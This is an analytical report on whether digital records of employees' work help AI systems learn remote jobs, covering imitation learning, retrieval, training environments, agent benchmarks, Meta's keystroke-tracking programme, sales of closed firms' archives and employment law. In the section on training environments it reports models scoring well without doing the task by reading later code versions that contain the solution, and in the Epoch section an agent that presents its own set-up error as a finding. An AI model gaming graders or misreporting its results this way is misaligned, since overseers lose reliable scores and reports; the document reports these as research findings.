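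This calculation assumes that one error does not make the next more likely, but with cloning it often does. Suppose the clone opens the wrong customer's account. The support agent rarely did that, so the clone's training included few examples of noticing the mistake and going back. In this unfamiliar situation, the clone is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave a limit on how bad this can get:

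J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the clone's expected total cost over a task, J(π*) is the expert's, and T is the number of steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is a complete failure. The clone's error rate, ε, is how often it departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert would meet. For a 10-step task with a 1% error rate, the extra cost is at most 10² × 0.01 = 1, or a tenth of the largest possible cost. For a 100-step task with the same error rate, it is at most 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the largest possible cost, so the limit no longer rules out failure at every step. These are worst cases, and the extra cost will be lower on most tasks, especially if a wrong click is easy to undo.

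One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the clone gets into. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the clone attempt the task, added the expert's answers for those situations to the training data, and repeated the process. After several rounds, the clone has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If a single mistake can be corrected within a few steps, the expected total error then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of the square of its length.

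An archive can't provide these answers, because it contains only the situations that people got into. The bank would need its support agent to keep working beside the system and correct it. Tools that suggest replies could collect these corrections when agents edit the suggestions. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already had skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

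Later theory is more favourable to learning from archives. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the logarithmic objective given above can avoid error that grows with the square of the task's length. Among other conditions, the expert must act consistently, and the learner must be able to represent how the expert chooses actions. The refund example fails the second condition because the agent's reasons came by phone, so no rule that uses only the tickets can reproduce her decisions. The result therefore removes much of the worry about long tasks when the record is complete, but not when important facts are missing.

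### Looking things up

An AI system can also use a record without further training. In retrieval, it searches a collection of documents when a question comes in and reads the most relevant passages before it answers. Usually, the system converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The support tool's links to technical documents served a similar purpose, although a person read those documents.

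Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, used retrieval to help agents operate unfamiliar programs. Their system finds the relevant sections of a program's manual, and a language model turns them into a step-by-step plan that names buttons and keyboard shortcuts. The agent follows the plan while looking at the screen. This helps because many functions are in menus that a screenshot does not show.

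A skill file is a set of written instructions that an AI system reads before doing a particular kind of task. A person can write one, or a language model can draft one from old messages and documents, as colleague.skill does with those of a co-worker. The guide that GPT-4o wrote from tutors' conversations in Cho and colleagues' test was much like a skill file. *UI-Mate* (2026) gives the agent an earlier demonstration of the same or a similar task instead of instructions.

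Retrieval and skill files need much less data than training. One good document may be enough, and a company can correct a mistake by editing the document. If the bank changes its refund limit, it can change a line in a file, whereas a clone trained on last year's refunds would keep using the old limit until the bank retrained it.

But a system can only look up what somebody has written down, and documents can contradict each other. If the bank's files contain two refund rules, a search will probably find both without showing which one the bank enforces. Yoon and colleagues note that manuals may not match a program's version, a company's settings or a user's permissions.

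### Practising in a copy of a workplace

In reinforcement learning, a system tries a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. To let systems practise office work without harming real customers, developers build environments, which are simulated workplaces with their own software and files. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI, describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal used by financial analysts. In the Excel copy, a task might be to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a correct table.

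A common training method, which Yoon and colleagues also use, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a system tries to issue a refund eight times and succeeds twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the system more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, they get the same reward and the system learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need tasks that are hard but not impossible. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

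Companies now sell these copies. The interviewees put the cost of a task at between $200 and $2,000, and one gave a figure of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Fleet, a startup that sells copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel, grew from $1 million to more than $60 million in annualised revenue in about a year or less, according to The Information.

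An empty copy of Slack can teach an AI system where the buttons are, but not much about how people use Slack at work. A company's archive can fill the copy with unanswered questions, missing attachments and three versions of the same budget. It can also supply tasks and their answers. For example, a developer could give the system the files that existed on 1 March and ask it to produce the budget that the company approved on 15 March. This is one reason developers have started to buy company archives.

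Unlike in cloning, the system here does not have to copy the steps that employees took, so it may find a faster way to produce the budget. But if the grader uses the employees' decisions as the right answers, information missing from the archive is still a problem. In the refund example, a system that practised only on the tickets could not match the agent's decisions more than 60% of the time.

An archive can also contain the answers to a task. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that models sometimes found ways to get a high score without doing the task, such as looking at later versions of a program's code that already contained the solution. In the budget task, a model could do the same with a message from 14 March that contains the final figures. Developers would have to remove everything that reveals the result but keep the background that makes the task realistic.

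### Learning without the employer's record

A company's archive is useful in all four routes, but an AI system may be able to learn the same work without it. Much of the material the researchers used was public. Lu and colleagues used YouTube videos, and Yoon and colleagues took their instructions for Slack from its public help centre. Yoon and colleagues also had a language model turn the manuals into practice tasks and judge from the last five screenshots whether the agent had completed each one. The agents improved across six programs without any demonstrations written for the purpose.

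He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, compared practice with cloning for agents that use websites. They started with small open models and gave them no outside examples. One version cloned its own successful attempts. In the other, a second model judged each proposed click or keystroke and marked it as useful or not, so the agent could also learn from attempts that failed. The table gives the share of tasks completed in three tests. For comparison, it includes WebSTAR, a pair of models that Yifei He and other researchers had trained earlier on an outside expert's steps:

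| Model | Expert steps used | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before further training | 0 | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| The same model, cloning its own successes | 0 | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| The same model, with judged practice | 0 | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |
| WebSTAR-7B | 100,000 | 47.0% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| WebSTAR-32B | 100,000 | 53.5% | 20.4% | 23.8% |

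Practice beat cloning in all three tests, though only slightly in the last. Compared with the model that practised, the WebSTAR models, which learned from outside examples, did better on WebVoyager but worse on the other two tests, even though the larger one has about four times as many parameters. The practice tasks used by He and colleagues came from WebVoyager, so if anything that test should have favoured their model.

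These results don't cleanly compare human demonstrations with reinforcement learning, because the WebSTAR models started from different base models and the "expert" in this line of research can be a stronger AI model instead of a person. The cloning in the controlled part of the experiment also used the agent's own attempts, which are probably worse training material than a skilled worker's. The results do show that an agent trained without any expert steps can match some systems trained on 100,000 of them, though none of the training used an employer's records.

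The clearest example of learning without a record of the work comes from video games. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which had previously taken teams of volunteers years (404 Media, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, October 2026). The AI had the finished game but not the original programmers' drafts, messages or code reviews. The task suits AI agents because software can automatically check whether the rebuilt code matches the game, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). The models may still have learned from records, because volunteers had already published a good deal of rebuilt code, but these were public records of other people's work on other games.

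A finished game is an unusually good test because the rebuilt code either reproduces it or does not. Office tasks seldom have a checkable outcome, meaning a result that a program can easily test without watching the work that produced it. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that reliable signals of success are rare in real desktop software. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that even in programming, many solutions can pass the tests while some are better designed than others.

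A language model can act as the judge instead, and it may not have to be very good. When He and colleagues trained an agent on a restricted set of steps from successful attempts, it completed 36.6% of WebVoyager tasks with a small model as judge and 36.8% with a stronger one. Rewarding only exact matches with the recorded action gave 34.7%. But it is easier to judge whether an agent found a product on a website than whether a reply to a bereaved customer was tactful. To judge the reply, the model would need some standard, which could come from past replies and how customers reacted to them.

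An employer's own record matters most for work that is hard to check and depends on facts that are not public. A system could learn to reset passwords or build a spreadsheet from manuals and practice, so losing a bank's archive would barely slow its learning. Public sources would not show which customers the bank usually forgives for a late payment, but the bank's past decisions would, provided staff had recorded the facts behind them.

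## What AI agents still miss in fully digital work

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by itself, using files and programs much as a person would. Researchers have tested agents on fully digital work, mostly without giving them an employer's archive. Their failures help show what else a worker knows, and whether a fuller record would have supplied that knowledge.

### Freelance projects without the client's history

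*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Each project has a brief describing the work, input files such as sketches or sound recordings, and the product the freelancer made. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people separately compare its product with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority say yes.

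Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed checklists were often not enough to score the products, because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The judges therefore also had to rely on their own sense of those standards. Their 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence that they applied the same standards, because almost every product failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of the products at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Agreement would be stronger evidence if agents succeeded more often, though Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the products became more complex.

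In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, matched the freelancer on 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Judges' comments on about 400 attempts gave several reasons for failure, and some attempts failed in more than one way. About 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files and 15% were inconsistent. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. An agent would not need to know anything about the client to avoid these mistakes.

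Scores then rose quickly. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about sixteen times the best score of 13 months earlier, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Agents taking the test don't see the client's earlier orders or emails, or any log of how the freelancer did the work, so the rise shows that agents can improve a great deal at remote work without any private trace of it. The models may still have learned from records of other people's work, such as published code and video tutorials.

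Mazeika and colleagues chose projects for the Remote Labor Index that did not require knowing the client's history. They left out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, and when a brief was unclear or a file was missing, they went back to the freelancer. The index therefore can't measure how much a client's history would matter in other jobs. For example, a client might write "like last time, but warmer", and an agent with only the brief would not know what was done last time.

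### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, which is closer to ordinary employment. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave the best agents of the time some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the group had given six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. People graded the results against the points they would check in a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

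Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

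In one of the October failures, the researchers gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic, but it produced a cluttered chart with far too much information. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. The model did not pick up the style from the examples, possibly because finished charts show what designers kept but not what they cut. An archive that included discarded drafts would show both, so a fuller record might have helped.

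In another failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It did not suspect its own set-up and presented the blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. The failure had nothing to do with records, since the agent's own results contained everything it needed to notice the mistake.

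Hong also found that the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests a problem for any training method that uses a model as the judge.

Eleven tasks from one research group are a narrow sample, and the average leaves out some work that models can already do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

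### Developers whose records are public

Open-source software should be a favourable case for the trace argument. Its developers publish the code, its change history and much of their discussion of bugs and new features. A language model can learn from this nearly complete record in training and read it during a task.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 experienced open-source developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, which took about two hours each. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was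 allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude models from early 2025.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and even after the trial they believed it had cut it by about 20%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' undocumented knowledge of their projects. One developer said his team knew about a "weird case of backwards compatibility", meaning an odd-looking line of code had to stay so that something older would keep working. The model did not have this information. Another developer compared the AI to a new contributor and said it did not pick the right place to make changes.

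But the projects' files also held things that the developers did not know. One developer learned from the AI that his project had a function for a certain kind of test. The AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well and helped more on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that it did badly partly because they had years of experience with the same code. Becker and colleagues call their analysis of causes speculative, since it relies on developers' comments and on small subsets of the tasks. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its output, so unreliable output was a problem even where the AI had the information.

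In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

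METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because developers had begun to hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 60 minutes without AI and 55 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. She submits only the eight short tasks because she does not want to risk having to do the long ones by hand. The trial then measures a saving of 8%, although AI would have saved her 76% of her time over all ten tasks. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason.

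If AI did become more useful to these developers during 2025, a fuller record is probably not the reason, because the projects already published almost everything they recorded. The models changed more, as did tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which work through a task on their own. Some of the knowledge that seemed to be missing in early 2025 may have been in the files already, but the older tools failed to find or use it.

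### The context that firms have to supply

Most companies do not keep their knowledge in one place the way a software project does. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied a million exchanges from August 2025 between Claude and the software of companies and developers. In 77% of them, the customer delegated a task with little back-and-forth or gave feedback only as needed, compared with about half of conversations in Anthropic's chat service.

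Appel and colleagues compare two jobs a company might delegate to Claude. To reorganise part of a large program, Claude may have to read all of the program's code, which a software company usually keeps in a central store. To plan how to sell more to an important customer, Claude would need the sales database and also what account managers, marketers and outside contacts know but have not written down.

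Appel and colleagues measured how much text customers sent to Claude for each kind of task and how much Claude wrote in reply, treating longer replies as a rough sign of more complex work. Across tasks, 1% more input went with 0.38% more output. At that rate, a task with twice as much output has about six times as much input (2^(1/0.38) ≈ 6.2). Customers pay for the text they send, so they have a reason to send no more than the task needs. Appel and colleagues conclude that access to information may limit complex uses more than the models' ability does.

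The conclusion is plausible, but the measurement supports it only indirectly. The data contain only tasks that customers had already given to Claude, so they leave out a company that wanted a sales plan but could not gather the information for it. Some customers may also have sent whole files because picking out the relevant pages would have cost more than the extra text. Anthropic sells the models, which gives it an interest in finding that something other than the models is holding customers back. Price does seem to matter little, though, since among similar tasks a 1% higher cost went with only 0.29% less use.

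Many of the failures described so far were ordinary mistakes that better models can avoid. The others involve four problems that an archive may not solve: some knowledge never entered a digital channel, some records are scattered or contradict each other, some facts change faster than the record, and some of what the work requires is not information.

### Knowledge that never entered the channel

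The account manager's sense of an important customer comes from calls, lunches and conversations in the corridor. Recording more of these exchanges would help an AI agent. If she sold to the same customer by video and software transcribed the calls, the agent could read what the customer complained about last spring. Remote work makes such recording easier, so of the things agents miss, this one best fits the argument that a digital trace makes work easier to automate.

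Recording is less useful for capturing reasons that nobody states. A log of the developer's screen would show him leaving the strange line of code alone, as he had done for years, without showing why. But he could explain it in a ten-word comment beside the line. Much of what the developers described is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't. An agent can also ask for the reason. If it proposes deleting the line and the developer explains why it must stay, the next agent can read his answer in the record.

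### Records that are scattered or contradictory

A firm may have recorded everything an agent needs but be unable to give it to the agent because the records are scattered. The terms of a deal may be in a contract, a later exception in an email, and the customer's real preferences in the notes of a salesperson who has left. Recording more would not solve this problem and could make it worse by adding more material to search. Developers in METR's first trial said AI did worse in large, complicated projects, which have the longest records.

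Appel and colleagues expect that some firms will have to pay for new data systems and reorganise themselves to bring the information together. Better search may reduce that cost, as agents can read far more files than a person would, and one agent found a test function that its developer had overlooked. Contradictions are harder to resolve by reading. An agent could infer from recent decisions which of the bank's two refund rules staff follow, but if those decisions are inconsistent too, there is no right answer until a manager chooses a rule.

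### Facts that change faster than the record

A fraud team may learn of a new scam at nine, warn the support staff by ten and write it up the following week. Until then, an AI agent that relies on the written guidance will treat the scam as an ordinary request. Recording the scam sooner would help, provided the agent reads new entries and gives them more weight than old ones, but a longer archive would only add more examples of past practice. Remote teams may have an advantage here over teams that pass on news by word of mouth, because a warning typed into the team's chat can reach an AI agent as quickly as it reaches the staff.

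Agents can also struggle with change even when they have all the information. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models had to follow company rules and handle changing responsibilities over simulated nine-hour days. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%. Because the office was simulated, the agents can't have failed by missing an in-person conversation. The large differences between models suggest that much of the difficulty is keeping track of what has changed, which newer models do better.

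### What is not information

The support agent's manager can approve a refund of any size. A system trained on every refund she approved might predict her decisions perfectly, but it would still need the bank's permission to approve one. If the refund turned out to be a mistake, the bank would want someone to answer for it, and the customer might want an apology from a person. Authority, accountability and trust can leave traces in a record, such as a signature or a friendly email, but a system does not gain them by learning to reproduce those traces.

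Appel and colleagues point out that a firm may be unable to use AI for a task because the model can't do the reasoning, the firm can't reach the data or a regulator hasn't given permission. Tests of agents mostly don't cover this problem. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work with clients and teams, and in METR's first trial another developer typically reviewed each change before it became part of the project.

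More recording would not give a machine authority, though it might persuade someone to grant it. If the bank logged the system's suggested refunds beside the manager's decisions for a year and found that they almost always matched, it might let the system approve small ones alone. But that log would record the machine's work, so the bank could start it tomorrow without an archive of past decisions. The bank could also accept the risk without a log. This barrier therefore protects remote and office jobs in much the same way, for as long as employers, customers and regulators want a person to be responsible.

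### The garbage can and the bitter lesson

People disagree about how much of this missing knowledge a machine needs. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick set out both sides in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (One Useful Thing, July 2025). The "garbage can" model from organisation theory describes organisations as places where problems, solutions and decision-makers are thrown together, so decisions often come from chance encounters between them.

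Mollick's main example comes from Ruthanne Huising, who studied teams that had to map how their own companies worked. The teams found processes whose results nobody used, duplicated work and half-official ways of getting things done. One chief executive put his head on the table when a manager took him through the map. If the people in charge don't know how the work gets done, the firm has no accurate description of it to give to a machine. On this view, companies have to map their real processes first and then build AI tools for each, which is slow.

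The opposing view draws on the "bitter lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Researchers spent decades putting human knowledge of chess into programs, but in 2017 Google's AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest such programs. Mollick suggests that the same might happen in office work. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding good final results such as a working spreadsheet. With this kind of training, a company might need only to define a good sales report and supply enough examples. The agent would find its own way to produce one, so the undocumented process would no longer matter.

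Mollick left the question open in 2025. By March 2026, in an interview published by the investment firm Insight Partners (2026), he argued that general models trained on outputs had begun to replace tools hand-built for particular processes. He thought companies would keep an advantage only where the process itself creates the value. In November, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI was almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks they do on a computer. He added that most jobs involve much besides using a computer.

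The detailed log of how people worked matters little under either view. If the garbage can view is right, the log leaves out the informal arrangements that make the work succeed. If the bitter lesson is right, a machine doesn't need the log, but it still needs examples of good results, and a company's archive may be the best source of them.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose even though the agents never saw how any of the freelancers worked, which supports the bitter lesson for self-contained projects. But Mollick's argument assumes that a company can define a good result, which can be hard. Mazeika and colleagues could not do it with checklists for the index and needed people to judge the products. A program can check who won a chess game, but most office work has no outcome that can be checked this way.

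Readers of Mollick's essay raised a different objection. One pointed out that a meeting with no obvious output may hold a team together. Another cited the writer G. K. Chesterton's rule that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why someone put it up. The developer's odd line of code is such a fence. If an automatic test covers the old case, an agent that deletes the line will see the test fail and can restore it without learning why it was there. If no test covers it, the first sign of the mistake may be a user's complaint.

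## Who can collect and use the records

Even a complete record of a job is useful to AI developers only if they can get it. In 2026, Meta recorded its own staff, startups that had shut down sold their old messages, and a spoof program in China turned co-workers' chat logs into AI agents.

### Meta's recording programme

Meta told its US employees in April 2026 that it was installing tracking software on their work computers. The Model Capability Initiative (MCI) would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted the data because its AI models struggled with things people find easy, such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut.

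Developers can also pay contractors to use a computer while software records them, as Standard Intelligence did for 40,000 hours. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a staff meeting that employees were better teachers than contractors because models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and Meta's staff were on average much more intelligent. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quoted the remarks from leaked audio. Basic computer tasks, such as using a dropdown menu, don't require unusual intelligence, so his argument makes sense only if Meta hoped to teach its models more than those tasks.

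A memo from Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, suggests that it did. He wanted agents to do most of the work while employees directed and reviewed it, and he wanted the agents to learn from the moments when a person had to step in. An old archive could not supply these corrections, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method also needs.

At first employees could not refuse. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Bosworth told one of them there was no way to opt out on a company laptop. He also confirmed that the software could record Gmail, and advised worried employees not to check personal email at work. Meta said it would use the data only to train models and not to judge anyone's performance. In the same week, it confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

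On 12 May, employees at several US offices found flyers in meeting rooms and toilets that called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build systems that could replace them. The petition also warned of leaks.

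In early June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, announced some concessions, including letting employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. Full exemptions were available only to people who regularly handled sensitive information, remote workers with limited bandwidth and those who could not easily keep a laptop plugged in, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*. The software would also summarise activity instead of storing the exact words people typed, and only a few engineers could see the raw data, according to heise's *After protests*. Summaries expose less about employees, but they are less useful for imitation learning, which needs the exact action that followed each screen.

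The exemption for bandwidth made remote work at Meta slightly harder to record than office work. The software ran on the laptop, so it otherwise recorded the same things wherever the employee worked.

The petition's warning about leaks soon proved right. On 18 June a worker discovered that everyone in the company could open MCI data, and Meta's first fix failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. On 22 June an engineer issued a formal security notice. The exposed data spanned 45,000 database tables and included private conversations, transcriptions and information about performance. One employee said it also included personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026).

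Meta paused the programme the same day. It said it had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at the data, but Bosworth admitted that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review. By mid-September Meta had neither resumed nor cancelled the programme, and it indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Business Standard noted that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on them, so the two months of recording provide no evidence that such data make an AI system better at office work.

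### Closed companies that sell their messages

An AI developer can also buy records that already exist. When the transcription and captioning company cielo24 closed, it sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails, Google Drive files and Jira task-tracking tickets. Its chief executive, Shanna Johnson, said it received "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to Forbes' *AI’s New Training Data* (2026). Johnson had not known how the company would pay its bills, and the money let it close in good order.

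That is one sale, described by a named seller. The figures for the wider market come from SimpleClosure, which helped cielo24 shut down and make the sale and has an interest in making the market look busy. SimpleClosure told Forbes that it had processed nearly 100 such deals in a year, typically for $10,000 to $100,000 each, and that the deals had brought in more than $1 million in total. heise's *Lucrative internal data* and Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* repeat these figures from Forbes, so they are not independent confirmation.

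These figures are hard to reconcile. A hundred deals at the lowest typical price would bring in $1 million. If the total was close to that and included $200,000 for cielo24, the other 99 companies received an average of about $8,000, which is less than the lowest typical price. Either the total was well above $1 million or many of the sales were below the typical range.

SimpleClosure's web page *For data asset buyers* mentions about 100 companies that "participated" and more than 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that the firm has analysed, though not necessarily sold. Simplify, a job site, has since repeated SimpleClosure's claim that more than 350 companies have supplied material, but nobody outside SimpleClosure appears to have checked that figure.

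Even the higher typical price is only a third of the $300,000 that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. But companies that are shutting down have little bargaining power, so the prices may reflect their need for cash more than how much a developer can learn from their files.

The demand seems real. Anthropic's leaders discussed spending up to $1 billion on simulated workplaces, according to a report by The Information cited by Gizmodo. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells AI developers a mock business for agents to practise in, told Forbes that developers need the "noise" of real workplaces to test models accurately. Ansari profits from this demand, but his explanation is plausible because invented workplaces are usually tidier than real ones.

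Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, doubts that companies have the right to sell such records, because the messages in them come from identifiable people. SimpleClosure says that it removes names, addresses and phone numbers before a sale. Removing every name also removes some of what a model could learn, such as whether the head of sales or an intern approved a discount. A broker could instead replace each person's name with a consistent code, but a reader who knew the company could then work out who was who.

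### colleague.skill and anti-distillation

In spring 2026 a Chinese engineer published colleague.skill on GitHub as a spoof. A user gives the program a co-worker's chat logs and documents, and it writes a skill file for an AI agent, with one part on how the person does the job and another on how they talk to others. The joke spread widely because some Chinese employers were already asking staff to write similar files about their own work.

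Nobody seems to have tested how well these agents do the job. An agent that imitates a colleague's favourite phrases can look more capable than it is. Much of its ability comes from the underlying language model, whose training may already cover what most people with the same job title do, as the test with mathematics tutors suggested. A fair test of colleague.skill would compare an agent given the colleague's file with one given only a job description.

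Programmers responded with "anti-distillation" tools. In AI, distillation means training one model to imitate another, and Chinese workers borrowed the word to describe extracting a person's know-how. An employee gives the tool the document the employer asked for, and the tool rewrites it to look complete but be of little use.

Suppose our support agent has written, "Before a refund above $500, look for several small payments in the past week, because fraudsters test an account first." The tool might turn this into "Review recent account activity carefully before processing large refunds." A manager who has never done the job might accept this version. The bank could test the file by having an agent handle a hundred old tickets with it and a hundred without it. If the results were the same, the file would be useless, but the bank still could not tell whether the employee had held something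 back or had little to add.

Anti-distillation protects only knowledge that the employer doesn't already have. If the support agent explained the pattern of small payments in the team's chat last year, the bank can get the explanation from the chat records.

### What the law allows

Ownership and privacy are separate legal questions. A company may own an email and still face limits on how it uses information about the person who wrote it.

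In the United States, an employer generally owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs. The software contract usually also gives the employer control of the records. Under Slack's *Privacy Policy*, the organisation that signed up for the service controls the messages and files, no matter who posted them.

American law also does little to stop employers from recording work. Federal law restricts the interception of communications, but employers can usually avoid the restriction by obtaining consent. California gives employees of larger companies the right to see their personal data and in some cases to demand its deletion. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, therefore slightly overstated the case when she told Reuters that there is no federal limit on surveillance of workers, and that state laws require at most that employers inform them in broad terms. But no general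 rule stops an American employer from training a model on its own work records. The obstacles tend to be more specific, such as a promise of confidentiality to a customer or the rules on medical data.

Employees of a closed company also have little protection. In a bankruptcy, US law restricts the sale of customers' personal data if the sale would break the company's privacy policy, but the restriction doesn't cover what employees wrote to each other.

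In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose data appear in a record, even if their employer owns it. The employer needs a legal basis for each use. Consent is a weak one because an employee may not feel free to refuse, a problem raised in The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). An employer could instead claim a legitimate interest in training a model, but it would have to show that this interest outweighs those of its staff. It must also consider why it collected the data. A bank that kept chats to settle complaints cannot assume that it may train a model on them.

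Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that a programme like Meta's would probably violate the GDPR. Italy forbids employers to track productivity electronically, and German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. In Germany, a works council, elected by employees to represent them, must also agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Meta did not install MCI in Europe, which Platformer attributes to these privacy and worker protections.

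European employers can still use some records. The GDPR does not apply to data that are truly anonymous, and a works council may accept a narrow project with good safeguards. For example, a bank and its works council might agree to train a model on support chats after removing everything that identifies the agent or the customer, though it would be hard to prove that a long conversation no longer identifies either of them.

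These laws protect Europeans from being recorded much more than from being replaced, because the records that help automate a person's job can come from other people. If Meta trained a model on its American employees' clicks, it could use the model to do similar work in Dublin.

Chinese law gives employers less ownership of their employees' work than American law does. Employees often keep the copyright in what they write for work, while the employer may use it in its business. For software and some technical drawings, the employer usually holds the copyright. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, allows an employer to process staff data without consent if this is necessary for managing human resources under properly adopted company rules. It is doubtful that building an agent to do someone's job counts as necessary. The exception covers employers, so a worker who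 feeds a colleague's messages to colleague.skill would normally need the colleague's consent.

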